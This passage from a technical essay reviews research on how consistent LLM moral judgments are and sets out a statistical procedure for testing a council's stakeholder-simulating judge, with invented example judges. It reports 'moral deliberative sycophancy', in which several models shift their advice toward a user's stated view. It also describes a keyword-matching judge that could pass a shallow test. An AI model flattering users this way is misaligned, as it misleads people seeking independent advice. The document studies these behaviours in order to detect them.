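Libert and colleagues describe two hypotheses that fit their results. Each model may have a stable policy that wording obscures, much as a faulty scale obscures a person's weight. Or there may be no policy apart from the responses to particular wordings, since a language model predicts each word from the exact text before it. If the first hypothesis is right, training on reworded prompts might make the policy more visible. If the second is right, such training can't be enough, and developers would have to control the prompts and settings and add outside checks.

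Averaging over more wordings can't distinguish preference sensitivity from prompt fragility, because the averages from two random halves of any large pool of wordings will roughly agree whether or not the judge has a stable policy. A stricter test is whether priorities estimated from one set of questions predict answers to new trade-offs, in other formats and in wordings by another writer. If the policy is stable, they should. Wording should also matter mainly when the choice is close, as in Huang's logistic curve.

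Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for one sign of such priorities, transitivity. If a model judges unfairness worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disobedience, it should also judge unfairness worse than disobedience. No ranking can describe a model's choices if they aren't transitive.

Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short scenes, such as a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon and an employee mocking his own company to competitors, and asked which was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles. Each model judged six sets of 21 pairs, decreasing in severity, with each set in two presentation orders, for a total of 60 choice sets across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so their results contain no random variation between runs.

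| What could describe the choices | Requirement | Choice sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The model favours the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, applied decisively | The same, with at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Drawing one of several rankings at random for each choice would give the same probabilities | 13 of 60 |

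The first result is stronger evidence of structure than it may seem, because if the direction of each preference were random, only 0.24 per cent of choice sets would fit a ranking, and we would expect none of the 60 to pass. But position bias could produce some of this structure. If the pairs always listed the principles in a fixed order, a model that always picked the first scene would produce a perfect ranking, and the reversed presentation would produce the opposite ranking.

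Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or which choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Many of these changes may be small, since a single reversed choice can count as a change, but others were larger. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and second from last in the reversed order.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its choice sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Those four averages also passed the mixture test, although none of Gemini's 12 sets had passed it separately. Averaging a stakeholder judge's verdicts over many wordings could similarly produce a list of the resident's priorities that the judge doesn't follow under any single wording. The shared ranking may also reflect the choice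 of scenes, since people had rated the physical harm scenes as more severe than the disloyalty scenes in every set. All five models ran without reasoning, and reasoning might have made their choices more consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model contains several rankings and uses different ones at different times. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in self-driving car dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If one ranking with independent random errors explained the choices, a model that picked x over y 70 per cent of the time and y over z 80 per cent of the time would pick x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. The models violated this rule more than such errors could explain, even when the prompt and the order stayed fixed. In most cases, a mixture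 of rankings predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

The mixture test is very strict, which helps explain why this result seems to conflict with the 13 of 60 sets that passed it. If a model is certain that x is worse than y and that y is worse than z, a 95 per cent probability that x is worse than z is enough to fail. Chawla and colleagues asked only which description predicted better. Their rankings also do not necessarily represent different values. They needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe how the small model OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of US cities, and those differences must reflect confusion about facts.

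In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, across seven models and four subjects. This is good evidence that the models' preferences are stable within one question format, but the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

The structure is weaker across formats, and the best evidence comes from models judging on behalf of a described person. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and separately how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers.

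Suppose the judge estimates that the resident would pay up to $1,500 a month for her flat above the square, which costs $1,400, and up to $1,900 for a quiet flat that costs $1,700. She would gain $100 from her current flat and $200 from the quiet one, so the quiet flat's rent could rise by $100 before she became indifferent between them. If the judge, asked directly, answers that the quiet flat's rent would have to fall by $50 to make her indifferent, its answers favour different flats.

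The two methods gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 12.5 per cent, the results clearly favoured opposite offers. Ford and colleagues repeated every question 15 times, so random variation doesn't explain these differences. But they had no answers from real people, who are also inconsistent about money.

Questionnaire results are similarly mixed. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models tests of personality and risk-taking and concluded that response bias drove the answers more than any trait did. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) repeated such tests and found stable differences between models, but the profiles also depended on the language of the questions.

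Training can remove one flaw in a model's judgments without producing a sound policy. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for arguing well about dilemmas from classic novels. The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it still had problems with reframed questions and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

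Together, these results suggest that the models have some real preferences, but not a single set that every format reveals. Their answers in one format don't reliably predict their answers in another. A stakeholder judge needs to apply the resident's policy rather than the model's own. A model with no stable ranking of its own might still apply the resident's ranking if the description states it, but otherwise its answer may depend on the format.

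### Reasons added during a conversation

Tennant, Henke and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked for moral advice (*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026). They used 200 dilemmas and four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In one dilemma, the user is buying supplies for a charity event on a small budget and notices that the cheap goods come from sweatshops. The user gives one reason for buying them and one against, then asks, "So what do I do?"

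Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four models tested, rated the final advice of all four from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample, its ratings exactly matched human ratings 86 per cent of the time.

| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| Reversing the order of the two reasons | Reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model |
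| Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one | Reversed the recommendation in 10 to 24% of cases |
| Adding the user's own view | Moved the average rating 0.04 to 0.13 points towards that view in three models |
| Adding a remark about something irrelevant, such as the weather | Moved the average rating by less than 0.03 points |
| Adding a relevant new reason | Moved the average rating by up to 0.66 points in the direction of the reason |

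The first two effects are flip rates, and the others are shifts on a scale that spans two points. The largest effect of the user's view is 0.13 points, or 6.5 per cent of that scale. This doesn't mean that 6.5 per cent of the recommendations changed.

Tennant and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero with a single random seed and did not measure repeat noise, so the flip rates probably include some of that noise. But noise can't explain why all four models gave more weight to whichever reason came last. This effect on the average rating was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages, so that the model had already replied after reading one side and its reply became part of the prompt. A council can avoid the problem by giving the judge the resident's whole description in one message.

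The models did distinguish relevant reasons from small talk. The largest average response to a new reason was more than 20 times the largest response to an irrelevant remark. Similarly, the judges responded far more to relaxed safety policies than to reworded ones. But remarks about the weather are easy to ignore. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent. Descriptions of residents are more likely than remarks about the weather to contain emotional details.

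A small response to a new reason isn't always a failure either. Claude was the least responsive of the four models, especially to reasons for acting in dilemmas about AI agents. In one case, a more ordinary dilemma, it advised a user on holiday to expose a resort that was exploiting local people. When the user added that guards were searching everyone's devices and the ferry left in two hours, Claude advised them to stay safe, remember the details and report the resort from home. The new constraints affected how the user could act, but not whether exposing the resort was right.

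Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the new reasons, to argue against each model's earlier advice. Most concerned time limits or physical constraints, so a stakeholder judge might not respond equally well to a change in how much the resident values quiet.

### Following a stated view

Tennant and colleagues tested the effect of the user's own view by having the model first ask what the user thought. The user replied, for example, "I think I should buy the inexpensive items. But what do you think?" GPT and both Gemini models then shifted their advice towards the user's view, while Claude showed no significant shift. The models also used more language justifying the user's preferred choice, such as reasons not to feel guilty about the sweatshops. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy" because the stated view influences the reasoning as well as the verdict.

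When a model gives advice, following the user's stated view is usually an error. Someone who asks whether to buy the goods wants an independent assessment, and wanting to buy them doesn't make the purchase more ethical. But a model simulating a stakeholder is supposed to follow that person's stated view. If the description says that the resident thinks late music would ruin the square, the judge should predict that she will reject the market, even if the model itself would recommend it.

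The difference is whose view it is. Suppose the council officer who runs the judge writes, "I think the market is a wonderful idea. Would she accept it?" The officer's enthusiasm is not evidence of the resident's view, so moving towards "accept" would be the same error as in advice. A judge that goes along with any opinion in its prompt could still pass a content edit, because its verdict would change with the resident's stated opinion.

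A tester can detect this by attributing the same opinion to different people. For example, one prompt could present "Late music would ruin the square" as the resident's view and another as the officer's, with everything else unchanged. If the chance of "reject" rises by 40 percentage points in the first case and 35 in the second, most of the apparent preference sensitivity is a general tendency to agree with the prompt.

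A model that resists its users' opinions might also resist those of the resident it speaks for. Tennant and colleagues' results don't show whether Claude would do this, since none of their conversations asked it to speak for someone else. Testing for this requires residents whose views the model would argue against if they asked it for advice, such as one who wants music in the square until dawn.

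## A test procedure with a worked example

The council can combine the earlier checks into a single test of its night-market judge. The test needs many proposals, because the verdict on any one of them either flips or doesn't. Suppose the council collects 200 proposals for the square, from late concerts to a reading room, to test whether the judge follows the resident's preference for quiet over jobs.

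1. Choose the prompt, temperature and answer format that the council will actually use, after testing the format with a crossed design like Huang's. Half the proposals offer "accept or reject" and half "reject or accept", and each proposal keeps its order throughout.
2. Write a reversed description, in which the resident values jobs over quiet. Before anyone runs the judge, three people mark which verdict each description implies for every proposal.
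3. Run the original description twice and one reversed description twice, to measure repeat noise in both.
4. Run five paraphrases of the original that people have checked for equivalence. Every proposal gets all five.
5. Add an irrelevant statement, such as that she invests her savings cautiously. In a few extra questions, about awning colours for example, state that she has no preference and check that reversing her priorities leaves the answers unchanged.
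6. Reverse her priorities in four different wordings, two of which avoid the words "quiet" and "jobs".
7. Run the judge without the description, then with the description but no proposal.
8. If possible, ask the resident herself about some of the proposals, and ask her again a week or two later.

This takes 14 runs per proposal, or 2,800 in total, plus a few for the awning questions and the missing proposal.

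The temperature in step 1 matters because it affects repeat noise and wording effects differently. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B 48 wordings of the instructions for 40 comparisons between two answers. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical runs disagreed fell from 35 per cent to under 1 per cent, but variation between wordings rose nearly fivefold. A council that tests its judge at one temperature and uses it at another could be badly wrong about how much wording matters.

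Step 2 should include some proposals whose expected verdict changes from "reject" to "accept", like the night market, and others whose expected verdict changes from "accept" to "reject", like closing a noisy bar that employs twenty people. Otherwise a judge that only became more agreeable after the edit would seem to follow her values. If the three people disagree about a proposal, the tester should report it separately, since there is no clear verdict to compare with the judge's.

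In step 7, when there is no proposal, the judge should answer that it can't tell. The tester can also try rules that need no understanding, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did to check whether simple shortcuts could beat their benchmark. If a rule that searches her description for the word "quiet" gets most of the verdicts right, the test can't distinguish a good judge from one that only matches keywords.

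The second interview in step 8 shows how much agreement is possible. If the resident repeats 90 per cent of her own verdicts and the judge matches 72 per cent of them, its normalised accuracy is 0.72/0.90 = 80 per cent. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites simulations, based on two-hour interviews, that reached 85 per cent by this measure on a US social survey.

### Four invented judges

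All the numbers in this example are invented. The people who marked the proposals judged that 90 of the 200 verdicts should flip when the resident's priorities are reversed. A flip counts as expected if it is one of those 90 and goes in the marked direction. All other flips in the example are on the 110 proposals whose verdicts should stay the same. The table uses one paraphrase and one reversed wording.

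| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips when the prompt is repeated | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Flips after the paraphrase | 12 | 44 | 0 |
| Flips after the reversal | 80 | 58 | 2 |
| Expected flips after the reversal | 76 | 31 | 2 |
| Excess flip rate, paraphrase | 2 points | 18 points | 0 points |
| Excess flip rate, reversal | 36 points | 25 points | 1 point |
| Directional ratio | 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
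| Share of the 90 expected flips found | 84% | 34% | 2% |
| Net directional change | 36 points | 2 points | 1 point |

For Judge A, the excess flip rate after the reversal is (80 − 8)/200 = 36 percentage points, and the directional ratio is 76/80 = 0.95. Net directional change is expected flips minus other flips, divided by the 200 proposals, which gives (76 − 4)/200 = 36 percentage points.

Judge A follows the stated values. It flipped 84 per cent of the verdicts that should have changed. It also flipped under 4 per cent of those that shouldn't have, which is about how often its verdicts change when the same prompt is run again. The council should still read the 14 proposals where the verdict should have changed but didn't, in case they have something in common.

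The paraphrase alone flipped 22 per cent of Judge B's verdicts, so its excess of 25 points after the reversal may partly reflect prompt fragility. If the reversal had affected B only as another rewording, about 20 of the 90 verdicts that should have changed would still have flipped (0.22 × 90), and each of those flips would count as expected if the original verdict was right. B flipped 31 of the 90, or 34 per cent, and 25 per cent of the other verdicts, a difference of 10 points with a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to 23. B may have some preference sensitivity, but this test doesn't establish it.

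Judge C's verdicts are nearly constant. Its paraphrase result and directional ratio are both perfect, but the ratio is based on only two flips. The problem shows up only in the low share of expected flips and the small net change.

Judge D has the same results as Judge A in every row of the table. They differ when the reversed description avoids the words "quiet" and "jobs", as in "She would put up with noise after dark if it brought people work." With this wording, A makes 78 flips, 73 of them expected, while D makes 15, 9 of them expected. D makes only 10 per cent of the expected flips because it was matching keywords. Its average over the two wordings would be 47 per cent, and it might pass for a moderately sensitive judge, so the tester should report each wording separately.

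Yang and colleagues list three ways to handle the fact that one value can be worded in many ways. Researchers can define the edit so narrowly that its wording no longer matters, show that the effect is stable across wordings, or estimate an average effect. They chose the third and compared edits with paraphrases of matched length. The keyword-free versions test whether the effect is stable across wordings, which exposes Judge D.

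### Comparing verdicts on the same proposals

Every version of the prompt uses the same 200 proposals, so the tester can compare flips proposal by proposal. McNemar's test does this by counting only the proposals that flipped in one comparison and not in the other. Suppose 24 of Judge B's verdicts flipped after both the paraphrase and the reversal, 20 only after the paraphrase and 34 only after the reversal. Then

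z = (34 − 20)/√(34 + 20) = 1.9,

which gives p ≈ 0.06. The evidence that the reversal flipped more verdicts than the paraphrase is therefore weak. An "exact conditional" version of the test gives p ≈ 0.08, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that version considerably less likely to detect real differences.

The tester shouldn't check for wording effects by comparing only the number of proposals the judge accepts under each wording. *Say It Another Way* (2025) points out that a paired test on such totals misses flips that cancel out.

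Five paraphrases of each of 200 proposals produce 1,000 verdicts, but these are not independent, because a close call is likely to flip under several wordings. If flips on the same proposal have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333 independent ones. To allow for this, Weng and colleagues used a bootstrap that resamples whole cases, each with all its verdicts. The council should resample whole proposals in the same way, and keep variants of one plan together, such as markets that close at nine, ten and eleven.

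The tester needs several paraphrases because any one could be unusual. If five paraphrases flip 5, 6, 6, 7 and 26 per cent of verdicts, the average of 10 per cent describes none of them. The tester should report all five rates and check whether the last paraphrase changed the meaning. Using every paraphrase with every proposal makes the rates comparable. In *JudgeSense*, each item came with only one pair of templates, so Bellibatlu and colleagues couldn't tell whether a template was unstable or its items were difficult.

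When each wording has only a few runs, repeat noise also makes the wordings look more different than they are. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3, but the order reversed when they corrected for noise. Their correction requires at least two runs of every wording, so a tester who wants to measure differences between the paraphrases precisely should also run each paraphrase at least twice.

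### Showing that wording has little effect

Judge A flipped 8 verdicts on repeats and 12 after the paraphrase. If 4 proposals flipped both times, McNemar's test compares the 8 that flipped only after the paraphrase with the 4 that flipped only on the repeat, and p is about 0.25. This doesn't show that wording has no effect on A. With only 50 proposals and the same flip rates, the test would also find no significant difference, yet the data would be compatible with a flip rate 7 points higher after the paraphrase than on repeats.

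An equivalence test presumes that there is an effect large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects beyond it in either direction. In practice, the tester can conclude equivalence if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

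Suppose the council had chosen a margin of 5 points, the practical threshold that Weng and colleagues set before their study. Judge A's excess is 2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so A would pass narrowly with that margin but fail with a margin of 3 points. With 50 proposals, the interval would run from about −4 to 8, and A would fail with either margin.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which was within the 10-point margin. Because the conclusion depends largely on the margin, a tester who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any judge pass.

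For numerical scores, the margin can depend on how much the scores normally vary. *GENIE* (2026), which measures the novelty of texts, tested its robustness to paraphrase with a margin of one fifth of the original scores' standard deviation.

Some results support neither conclusion. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered 87 combinations of judge and task steady enough to interpret. In 36 of these, the estimated wording effect was smaller than the test could reliably detect, and they call those results "uninformative rather than null".

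### How many proposals are enough?

For the equivalence test, a rough estimate of the number of proposals is

n ≈ 6.2v/(M − e)²,

where v is the share of proposals that flip in only one of the two comparisons, M is the margin and e is the true excess flip rate. The factor 6.2 gives an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true excess is e, and at most about a 5 per cent chance when it is as large as the margin. This factor applies when e is clearly above zero. If e is zero, the estimate can land too close to either end of the margin by chance, and the factor rises to 8.6.

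For Judge A, v is 12/200 = 0.06. If wording had no effect on A, a margin of 5 points would require 8.6 × 0.06/0.05² ≈ 206 proposals. If the true excess is 2 points, the same margin requires 6.2 × 0.06/0.03² ≈ 413. With 200 proposals, a judge like A would pass only a little more than half the time, so A's narrow pass was partly luck.

Measuring the reversal takes far fewer proposals because its effect is much larger. With 90 expected flips, the 95 per cent interval for the share that Judge A finds is already about 77 to 92 per cent. Most of the extra proposals are for measuring small wording effects. For these, Weng and colleagues calculated that 200 cases would give an 80 per cent chance of finding an excess of 7 points, and that 300 would give more than an 85 per cent chance of finding one of 5 points.

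These calculations assume that the proposals resemble those the council will consider later, since easy cases hide wording effects.

### Averaging verdicts over paraphrases

If the judge is fragile, the council can run it with several paraphrases of the description and average the verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy with five wordings of a judge's instructions. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores.

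| Dataset | Usual wording | Best single wording | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two texts (UPHELD) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Conversations (Topical-Chat) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Chatbot answers (LLM-Arena) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The average did better than the best single wording on all three datasets. Taking the most common score gave correlations of only 0.44 to 0.47, perhaps because it discards the information in the other scores. Subasic and colleagues favour a stricter rule that counts a score only if more than half the wordings agree on it, which raised the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.63. But on tasks with rating scales, 41 per cent of items had no such majority, and a council can't leave out proposals that lack one. Using the average for those items gave correlations of 0.51 to 0.61, which was worse than simple averaging on two of the three datasets.

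The gain may not come from varying the wording, since five runs of a single wording also reduce noise. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't include that comparison. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight runs of one prompt. The council could compare the two methods using the same number of runs. Repeating one prompt can't average out the effect of its wording, however. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 identical runs was enough to match the majority of 50 with 95 per cent probability, but a second prompt template still changed some majority verdicts.

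An accept-or-reject judge may also gain less from the use of several wordings. On yes-or-no tasks, the usual wording already matched the majority answer across the five wordings 94.7 per cent of the time.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over several wordings can't correct an error that all the wordings share. Feng and colleagues divide a judge's squared error into the variation of its verdicts around their average and the squared distance of that average from the right answer. Suppose the resident would reject the market, so the right probability of "accept" is 0, but the judge gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 under five wordings. The mean squared error of a single wording is 0.66. Averaging removes the 0.02 that comes from differences between the wordings, but the other 0.64 remains because the average, 0.8, is still wrong.

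A majority vote can make a shared error worse, just as a large panel of simulated residents magnifies a slight lean. If 60 per cent of wordings lead to the wrong verdict and their errors are independent, a majority vote across 25 wordings will be wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

In practice, errors are seldom independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, 25 votes provide about as much information as one. Those votes shared a prompt, and votes from differently worded prompts may be less correlated. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the prompt style didn't eliminate shared errors. Its ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

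Using judges from different developers doesn't solve the problem when the models share a view that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective questions, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 and 66 per cent as much as people agreed with each other. On a question with checkable requirements, the figure was 88 per cent. Combining the judges moved the scores towards the models' shared view, not the human one. Several models could likewise agree that the resident would welcome a charity concert when she wouldn't.

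Averaging would affect the four invented judges differently. Judge B might improve if it responds weakly to the stakeholder's values but wording effects obscure that response. For example, if B accepts the night market for 40 per cent of wordings when she values quiet and 60 per cent when she values jobs, averaging would make the difference easier to see. If B accepts it for half of the wordings in both cases, averaging would only produce a steady 50 per cent. Judge C would remain constant. Judge D's response to her values would depend on the share of paraphrases that contain the keyword, and if all of them did, D would look as good as Judge A.

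An averaged judge is a new judge, so the council has to test it again, with paraphrases that weren't used in the average.
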